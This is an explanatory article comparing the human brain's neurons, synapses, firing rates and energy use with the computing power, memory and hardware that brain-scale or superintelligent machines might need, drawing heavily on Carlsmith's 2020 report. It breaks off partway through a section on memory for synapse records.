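# Could neuromorphic or optical supercomputers match the human brain, and what hardware would superintelligence need?

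## The brain's figures and the hardware terms

A brain-scale computer has about as many artificial neurons and synapses as a human brain has biological ones. Engineers and forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades, because the brain is the only known system that can do everything a human mind does, and because it does this with little more than a litre of tissue and about 20 watts. Would a supercomputer match the brain if it were built from brain-like or light-based components, with its working parts packed as tightly as the brain's, and ran at the brain's speed or faster? And how much hardware would be needed for a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks?

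Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons and synapses. An ordinary processor fetches numbers from a separate memory, computes with them and writes the results back, in step with a clock. A neuromorphic chip usually keeps memory beside the circuits that use it, and it computes only when a pulse arrives from another artificial neuron. Optical (or photonic) processors do part of their arithmetic with light instead of electric current. For example, one may represent a number by the brightness of a beam and dim the beam by a set fraction to perform a multiplication, while electronics handle most of the storage and control. The categories overlap, since engineers can make artificial neurons out of optical parts.

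### Neurons, synapses and transistors

The brain has no transistors, so "transistor density" has to be redefined in biological terms before anyone can give a figure for the brain.

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Chip designers wire a few transistors together to make a logic gate, which performs an elementary step such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". A circuit that multiplies two numbers needs hundreds or thousands of transistors.

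A neuron is a living cell. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats the basic account of how neurons signal as more or less settled science. Branching extensions called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. The cell pumps ions (charged atoms) across its membrane to maintain a resting voltage of some 60 to 70 millivolts between inside and outside. Incoming signals push that voltage towards or away from a threshold. If the voltage crosses the threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. A spike lasts only milliseconds, and in most neurons it either happens in full or not at all.

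The axon ends in many branches, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse. A spike that reaches the synapse lets calcium into the end of the axon, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and slightly raise or lower its voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this voltage change in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the recent activity of both cells, along with other factors. This process, called synaptic plasticity, probably accounts for a large part of learning.

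A synapse stores a strength, transmits a signal and adapts. A transistor on its own only passes or blocks a current, so matching a synapse takes many of them. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of neuromorphic engineering from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse. Fast on-chip memory, known as SRAM, takes six transistors per bit, so storing five bits takes 30 transistors, and multiplication and learning require more. Denser kinds of memory need fewer transistors, and Carlsmith lists other estimates as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse. But the 4.7 bits describe only the shape of the dendritic spine, the small bump that forms the receiving side of most synapses. They leave out the local chemistry and the chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter, which varies between release sites from under 10% to over 90%.

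Speed, however, reduces the number of circuits a digital machine needs. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and usually far less often, while digital circuits run through billions of cycles in the same time. One multiplier can therefore do the work of a great many synapses by processing them in turn. Olin-Ammentorp points out that in most digital machines an artificial neuron is a set of instructions that any processor can run, not a physical component. So the number of transistors needed per synapse depends on the machine's design, and above all on how much it reuses its circuits.

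### What "as dense as the brain" could mean

The simplest measure is the number of elements, either neurons or synapses. Dividing that number by volume gives density in the ordinary sense, which for the brain is roughly 10^8 to 10^9 synapses per cubic millimetre. A machine could have as many parts as a brain but leave most of them idle, so a third measure is operations per second. A fourth is the energy used per operation, and a fifth is the number of connections per element. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, while a logic gate usually passes its output to a handful of other gates, so a machine could match the brain's number of elements but still differ from it by having too few connections.

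A machine can match the brain on one of these readings and fall far short on another. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith lists at about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, does more arithmetic than many estimates of the brain's requirement, but it fills a hall, which is vastly more space than a brain takes up.

The operations in that figure are floating point operations: additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two numbers that the computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The number performed per second is written FLOP/s. Two machines with the same FLOP/s can do different amounts of work if their numbers differ in precision. A standard floating point number takes up 32 bits, a half-precision one takes 16, and some AI hardware uses even fewer. For the brain, the natural unit is the synaptic operation, the processing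 of one spike arriving at one synapse. A FLOP/s figure for the brain estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's job, and doesn't imply that neurons perform floating point arithmetic.

The estimate is also incomplete because Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that memory and data links are adequate. He warns that without them the arithmetic units would sit idle, so a FLOP/s figure alone is not enough to determine whether a computer could do what the brain does.

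A brain model runs in real time if it takes one second to simulate one second of brain activity. A machine whose components are far faster than neurons can still run the model slower than real time if each component has to simulate too many neurons or wait too long for data.

### How well the brain's numbers are known

For about half a century, the accepted number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016, *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*). The figure that replaced it, 86 billion, comes from a technique called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, count a sample and scale up.

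The precision of "86 billion" is misleading. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined the 2009 study, which covered four brains, all from men, with a mean of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Because the sample is so small, the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found a mean of 67 billion, with a range for the average of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, and if neuron number rose in proportion to weight, correcting for weight would raise their mean to about 79 billion. Among the five women, however, heavier brains did not have more neurons. Goriely concludes that there is no clear way to reconcile the two results.

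Lent, whose group had produced the lower count, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defends the usual figure and stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, though he too recommends caution in using such numbers. Goriely is right that four brains are too few to justify three significant figures. The dispute matters little for a hardware comparison, because the full range of 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two.

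Neurons are also spread unevenly across the brain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) places about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. A machine with as many neurons as the cortex would have less than a fifth of the brain's total.

The number of synapses is far less certain than the number of neurons. Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can resolve them, and they start to decay soon after death. The usual range, 10^14 to 10^15, follows from textbook averages of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 but acknowledges this greater uncertainty. Olin-Ammentorp keeps the full tenfold range, with a median of about 6,000 synapses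 per neuron. Because synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, this tenfold uncertainty carries over into almost every estimate of the memory or arithmetic a brain-scale machine would need.

Average firing rates are also hard to determine. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second for short periods, but the brain's energy supply is too small to sustain an average anywhere near that. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled up an existing analysis of rat neurons to the larger human cells to estimate how much energy a spike uses. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, restoring the balance of ions after one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. The available ATP can support an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each of 19 billion cortical neurons. By the same reasoning, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the entire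 brain normally consumes.

Recordings from living brains suggest somewhat higher firing rates. Olin-Ammentorp uses a mean of 0.7 spikes per second, at which a neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 incoming spikes a second and fires once every 1.4 seconds. Recordings may overestimate the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which implies some 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second for the whole brain. The distribution behind any such average is lopsided. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes a small number of very active neurons and an excess of cells that rarely fire.

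Power use is the most certain of the brain's figures. Balasubramanian's *Brain power* (2021) puts it at 20 watts, which is a fifth of the body's energy use, though the brain makes up only 2% of the body's weight. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) gives about 15 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) gives 15 to 25. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. The brain therefore draws its 20 watts fairly steadily, and part of that power keeps its cells alive.

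The same two works give the brain's volume as about 1,200 cubic centimetres (2013) and 1,350 cubic centimetres (2019), and the average brain weighs around 1,400 grams. A more exact volume would be of little use, because healthy brains differ in size by up to a factor of two without a comparable difference in ability.

### Matching the brain's size, its abilities or its workings

A machine could reach all of these numbers and still be useless, because they describe hardware. "Matching the brain" often means something else, such as performing the same tasks, where the machine takes the same inputs as a person and produces outputs as good, by any method. Carlsmith frames his question this way and compares it to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. An engineer can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do what the steel does, but this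 doesn't show the smallest number that would work. The question "how many bricks are equivalent to this steel bridge?" has no answer until somebody specifies how they should be equivalent.

Superintelligence is defined by performance alone, so a system could qualify without neurons, spikes or any other resemblance to a brain.

Matching the brain can also mean reproducing how it works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Whole brain emulation applies the stricter standard to an entire brain. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood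 memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows that enough computing power to run a model of every neuron is not enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. An ordinary laptop can easily run 302 simple model neurons. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked knowledge of how the worm's neurons respond to one another, which a map of the connections does not supply. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite models that reproduce specific behaviours.

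## Estimates of the brain's computing power and what they assume

Most estimates of the brain's computing power multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and then by the number of floating point operations a computer would need to process each arrival. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. A computer would need 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s to keep up if each arrival took one operation, and up to 10^17 FLOP/s if each took 100.

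Carlsmith gives the most weight to the resulting range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls this approach the mechanistic method because it starts from the brain's mechanisms and adds up the computation needed to model them closely enough to perform the same tasks. Some of the reasoning came from Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now heads the AI company Anthropic.

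### How each input moves the answer

Most earlier versions of the calculation gave higher numbers. Carlsmith lists many of them, including those of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010). The table below shows their inputs, and the last column gives each total recalculated with an average of one spike per second.

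| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Allowance per event | Total per second | Total at 1 event per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synaptic operation | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 (he rounds to 10^17) | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 50 FLOPs | 6 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

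The original totals lie within a factor of 25 of one another, but at a common rate they span a factor of 120. The originals are closer partly by luck, because Kurzweil assumed the fewest synapses and the highest rate, and the two roughly cancelled.

The firing rate is the most clearly wrong input in the older work. By Lennie's energy accounting, an average of 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the entire body does, so the average across all neurons cannot be 100 or 200. Kurzweil's later estimate, from 2005, derived 200 events per second from a reset time of five milliseconds, but a reset time limits how fast a connection could work and doesn't show how often spikes arrive. Carlsmith still thinks an average of 10 is possible, though Lennie would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred.

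Sarpeshkar's two estimates show how much the total depends on the number of operations assumed per synaptic event. In 1997 he counted 2.4 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex at 7.5 spikes per second, or 1.8 × 10^15 events per second. In 2010 he used the same number of synapses and a lower spike rate but assumed about 50 operations per event, and his total rose more than thirtyfold. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil assumed 1,000 calculations per event to cover complicated interactions inside the receiving neuron. His total was 10^19 calculations per second, which he offered as an upper bound for simulating a particular personality.

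The totals are also in different units. Bostrom counted every bit of signal as an operation. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, arrived at 10^14 bits per second in 1996, then divided by 64, the number of bits in the words that large computers used, and reported about 10^12 operations per second. Nearly all these estimates use the same kind of calculation, so their agreement provides little independent support. If counting spikes at synapses is the wrong way to measure what the brain does, all the estimates that rely on it are wrong.

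### What one arriving spike costs

The simplest model of a synapse needs one addition per spike, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks multiply before they add, because their units pass on graded values that correspond loosely to firing rates. A spike either happens or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. The highest resolution among the estimates Carlsmith gathers is about seven bits, for a neuron's voltage, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

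Real synapses release neurotransmitter unreliably, but drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes a computer very little work, and most neural network models leave the randomness out altogether. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it's an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways. The receiving cell's voltage also changes gradually, because its channels open and close over several milliseconds, and the exact shape of this response can determine whether two inputs add up to a spike. Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for modeling the response. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that with some margin.

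A less obvious assumption is that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, a thousand to ten thousand times the number of spikes that arrive, and each update may take several operations. Programmers can avoid most of this work. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who ran a large cortical simulation at IBM in 2009, updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Ordinary AI hardware often multiplies by zero needlessly, and neuromorphic design aims partly to avoid this.

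### Deciding when to fire

A neuron also has to turn its inputs into spikes, and modelling this step can take as much computation as modelling the synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one. But a neuron's voltage changes continuously, and a computer that recalculates it every millisecond performs a thousand or more updates for each spike the neuron sends, so the two ratios roughly cancel.

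How much depends on the model. A rectified linear unit, the standard artificial neuron in AI, adds up its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of 1950s neuroscience, follows the separate ion currents through the membrane. Carlsmith scales these and two far more expensive models up to 10^11 neurons:

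| Model of one neuron | Operations per step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, without dendrites | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate one cortical neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed physical model of that neuron | about 10^10 per ms, very uncertain | uncertain | perhaps 10^24 |

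Experiments give some support to the lower estimates in the table. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported in a 2016 talk that a simple model of cells in the retina, one filter followed by one non-linear step, matched their responses to a naturalistic film with a correlation of 80%. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at about 85 to 90%, so the model had little room to improve. Cortical neurons have been harder to model. In 2014 Naud and colleagues built a model with two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the main dendrite. Its spikes coincided with those of a real cell only half the time, though the score was 72% after they allowed for the cell's own unreliability.

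Most of this work used cells or tissue in a dish, where the inputs differ from those in a living brain. Nobody knows how accurate a neuron model must be, because in most parts of the brain nobody knows what task a given neuron helps perform. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting human conversation. Statistics on common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking might predict much of it without enabling anyone to produce a meaningful sentence. Similarly, a neuron model might score highly but fail to capture what the neuron contributes to its task.

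Carlsmith nevertheless judges that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more than enough. He takes its 10^17 FLOP/s as his high estimate for firing, and 10^13 FLOP/s as his low estimate. Some shortcuts could reduce the computation further. For example, the computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to him that a computer might collect a neuron's inputs over several milliseconds and then work out all at once which spikes the neuron would have sent.

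### Dendrites

Models that require less computation treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real neurons receive inputs through a branching tree of dendrites, and the branches can do their own processing. A branch may respond far more strongly to several inputs close together than to the same inputs scattered across the tree, and some dendrites produce local spikes. In recordings from living animals by Moore and colleagues (2017), dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as their cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, and the brain's supply is limited, so these dendritic spikes probably serve a purpose.

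Carlsmith uses an example to estimate how much more arithmetic this requires. In it, a point neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation and each non-linear step takes ten, for a total of 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step, which takes 110 operations. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final non-linear step, which takes another 20. The total is 1,120, or about 11% more, even though the new model can compute things the point neuron can't. A tree cannot have more branching steps than inputs, so under these assumptions even the most elaborate tree would need only about eleven times as many operations as the point neuron.

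A weakness of this argument is that it compares dendrites with a model that processes every input at every time step, whereas the synapse budget in the main calculation counts operations only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, 100 to 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the budget by 100 to 1,000.

The strongest evidence for high computing requirements in Carlsmith's review comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. A good fit required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith estimates that this takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 cells. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128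 units was enough. Nearly all of the difficulty therefore came from the slow, voltage-dependent currents through those receptors.

There are good reasons to hesitate before multiplying by 10^11. The cell was itself a simulation, and nobody knows how accurate it was. The researchers presented the size of their network as an upper bound and expected that others might find a smaller network. They also aimed to reproduce individual spikes and the voltage very precisely, which task performance may not require. The computation needed to predict a system also doesn't measure what the system can compute. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a direct test in which a single living neuron is taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal,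 but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it could work.

### Learning, glia and chemical signals

The estimate so far treats synaptic weights as fixed, but a machine that can do everything a person can do must also be able to learn new skills. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, and this is one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method.

Many of the changes involved in learning are too rare to add much computation. In adult mice, about 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappear over two weeks and a similar share form, which is very few events compared with 10^14 spike arrivals per second. Faster changes in synaptic strength could also take little computation. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the cells on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps three to five operations. Gradient descent,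 the method used to train modern AI, works backwards through a network to find how each weight contributed to an error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that this model multiplies the computation by 2 to 30.

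Energy use also suggests that learning adds only modestly to the computation required. Lennie attributed over half of the cortex's energy to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If the arithmetic needed to model each process were proportional to the energy it uses, including learning would at most double the total. This inference is weak, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to model.

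Carlsmith estimates that learning takes 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike, the same range as for the synapse's immediate effect. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that this could be far too low, because the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith replies that nobody can rule out a high number, but that ignorance about learning is not in itself a reason to expect one.

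Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, might also add to the estimate. Some clearly process information, although biologists long thought that glia mainly fed and maintained neurons. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing, then trigger a change of behaviour. But glia may not add much to an estimate that already covers 10^14 or more synapses, because they are about as numerous as neurons and many of their signals take seconds. A computer that updated 10^11 glial cells ten times a second, at 100 operations per update, would need 10^14 FLOP/s, well inside the existing range.

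The brain's slower chemical messengers probably add even less to the computing power needed. Neuropeptides are large molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of neurons at once. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them. A model that left them out might fail, because they can change how an entire circuit behaves, but including them takes little computation because their release is rare and many cells share the same signal.

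### Estimates that start from a task

The functional method avoids these arguments about biological detail. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computing power the computer needs, and scales that up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, chose the retina, which performs the first stage of visual processing before signals leave the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 per second for the whole brain.

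Both the retina estimate and the scaling to the whole brain are uncertain. The retina also adapts to changes in light, anticipates motion and signals when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), finds that the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether they are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Later researchers trained deep neural networks to predict the retina's output. Networks covering the whole retina might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Together, the two sets of estimates span eight orders of magnitude, so they can do little to correct the mechanistic range.

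Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, because image-recognition networks can sort pictures into a thousand categories about as accurately as people do. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, needs about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so keeping pace would take 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count would put the whole brain at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the networks make mistakes that no person would. Carlsmith adjusts for such differences and treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

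Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a broader comparison in 2019. For deep learning systems that handle vision, speech recognition and translation, he compared the computing power each one used with the share of the brain that might do similar work. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain's functional capacity.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how often a system passes a message along a link in a network, and put the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 × 10^9 TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. A computer with the brain's message traffic would therefore typically have between 10^16 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This method accounts for data traffic, which every other estimate here leaves out.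 But converting TEPS to FLOP/s assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers, where the ratio reflects what engineers chose to build. Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage further work and says he has not vetted its results.

### A higher claim from 2025

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025), a preprint from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, estimates the brain's computing power at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about sixty times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Ma and Guo simulated small groups of model neurons, mostly five or ten at a time. A group could settle into different repeating patterns of activity, depending on which neurons fired first and when. They propose that the brain stores information in such patterns, and they estimate its storage capacity by counting the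 possible patterns.

Ma and Guo then derive the computing power from the storage capacity. They convert about 7.5 × 10^18 bytes to bits and divide by 192, because a calculation with two inputs and one output involves three 64-bit numbers. They then divide by 50 milliseconds, the assumed length of a pattern. The result is the storage estimate expressed as calculations per second. It makes sense only if the brain works through its entire memory twenty times a second, for which they offer no evidence.

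The storage figure is weaker still, because the number of possible patterns depends on the smallest timing difference that separates two patterns. Ma and Guo use the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. Their own simulations advanced in steps of a hundredth of a millisecond, some 10^38 times longer. In real neurons, random noise in the ion channels can shift a spike by as much as milliseconds, so any information at finer scales would be lost. Ma and Guo acknowledge that the biological limit is unknown and suggest it might lie between attoseconds and picoseconds, but even a picosecond is a billion times shorter than a millisecond.

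Ma and Guo's more cautious estimate, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, is roughly 150 bits per synapse, compared with 4.7 bits in Olin-Ammentorp's review. Their headline figure is 900 times larger because they assume that the brain nests its small groups inside larger ones in a repeating fractal structure, with extra patterns at every level. Applying the same conversion to the cautious estimate gives about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

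A second calculation in the same preprint gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations, roughly one per synapse, and that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Neurons can't recover quickly enough to fire any faster, and the brain could never supply the energy for all of them to fire at that rate. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, the same range as the simplest estimate based on counting synapses.

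Ma and Guo also support their figure by pointing out that it falls just within the physical limit on what the brain could compute with the energy it uses, but any lower figure would too. The preprint gives no good reason to raise the older estimates.

### "Enough" and "required"

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both probabilities are his own judgments, formed after consulting more than 30 experts, and not experimental results. He trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

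An estimate of how much computing power is enough to match the brain may be far above the minimum. When the mechanistic method gives 10^17, that is only the computing power needed for one particular way of imitating neurons. To show that this much is required, researchers would have to rule out every design that needs less, including those nobody has thought of, and they can't do that by studying the brain.

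Carlsmith finds stronger reasons to think the mechanistic method overestimates the brain's computing power than to think it underestimates it. Neurons are noisy, and many of them seem to carry overlapping information, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful. The brain also evolved under constraints that a programmer doesn't face. It had to be made of living cells that grow and need food, and its design could never be restarted from scratch. Someone who estimated an ordinary computer's FLOP/s by modelling its parts, as the mechanistic method does with neurons, could also easily get too high a number.

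In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of their field to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter everything inside the chip, which nobody can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. If those methods can't explain a chip that engineers designed, it is hard to be confident about which details of a neuron a model can safely omit. That uncertainty weakens arguments that the details matter as well as arguments that they don't.

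### Why the brain has no single FLOP/s equivalent

Carlsmith distinguishes four main things people could mean when they ask how many FLOP/s the brain "has" or which computer is "equivalent" to it.

On one reading, the brain's computing power is the fewest FLOP/s that could perform its tasks by any method. This minimum has a definite value in principle, but the brain provides only indirect evidence about it. Christiano thinks the brain may provide better evidence for some tasks, because its methods for them might be close to the most efficient possible. Carlsmith doesn't investigate this claim.

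Another reading adds that the computer must perform the tasks in a brain-like way, which requires specifying how closely it must resemble a brain. A program that tracks every ion channel resembles a brain in many more respects than one that copies the firing rates of large groups of neurons, but it needs vastly more computing power. Nothing in neuroscience establishes either as the proper standard, so the estimate depends on the level of detail chosen.

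On a third reading, the system must be one that people could actually find, through engineering or training. The most efficient program might be too hard to find to be of practical use. But what people can find depends on their methods, their data and how long they search, so the answer would change as the technology does.

The brain has no floating point units to count, so it can't be rated like a manufactured computer, which is what the last reading requires. Any rating has to be based on what the brain can do or on how closely a machine should copy it, as in the earlier readings.

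### Copying the brain in finer and finer detail

The cost of demanding a closer copy is clearest in the 2008 study of whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to run a brain model at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
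| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The metabolome, meaning the small molecules of the cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These numbers are rough even for this field. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't seem to follow from the method used elsewhere in the table. Multiplying 10^15 elements by 10 operations each and 1,000 time steps per second gives 10^19, ten times the table's figure. Molecular-level estimates are rougher still. Henry Markram, who led a large European effort to simulate the brain, said in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is less than one ten-trillionth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single molecules, so the two estimates evidently assume very different models.

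The 10^18 estimate for spiking neurons is also higher than Carlsmith's whole range, although his range covers spiking neurons too. Much of the gap arises because Sandberg and Bostrom count operations for every element at every time step, while Carlsmith counts them for a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second and a one-millisecond time step, that difference alone accounts for a factor of 1,000.

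Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked people at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation how far down the table a copy would have to go. Most seemed to expect a level between spiking neurons and the metabolome, or between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The group was small and self-selected, yet its range still spans a factor of ten million. The 10^43 figure is 18 orders of magnitude above the top of that range, and would matter only if thought depended on the random motion of individual molecules. A brain that sensitive would have trouble working at all, because its molecules are always moving randomly.

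## Memory and data traffic in brain-scale simulations

Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimates assume adequate memory and data links. A computer that simulates a brain-sized network must store a record of every synapse, look up the relevant records each time a neuron fires, and send the spike to every chip that holds a receiving neuron.

### The memory that synapses take up

In a brain, the route of an axon determines which cells its spikes reach. Model neurons in an ordinary computer have no wires between them, so the program must store their connections as data. A minimal record of one synapse contains the number of the receiving neuron, the synaptic weight and the delay, which is the time a spike takes to arrive. Four bytes are enough for the neuron's number if each chip numbers only its own neurons. With two bytes each for the weight and the delay, the record takes eight bytes.

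At eight bytes each, 10^14 synapses take up 800 terabytes, and 10^15 take up 8,000 terabytes. The weights are a small part of this, since at the 4.7 bits per synapse in Olin-Ammentorp's review, 10^14 weights would fit into about 59 terabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a high-end graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs much of today's AI, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Holding 800 terabytes would take nearly 2,800 of them, however little arithmetic the network needed.

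Working programs need more than eight bytes per synapse, because they also store the state of each neuron, the indexes used to find the synapses each spike must reach, and buffers for spikes in transit. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a GPU version of NEST, a widely used simulator for spiking networks. In the main scaling test, each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, which allows at most 25 bytes per synapse.

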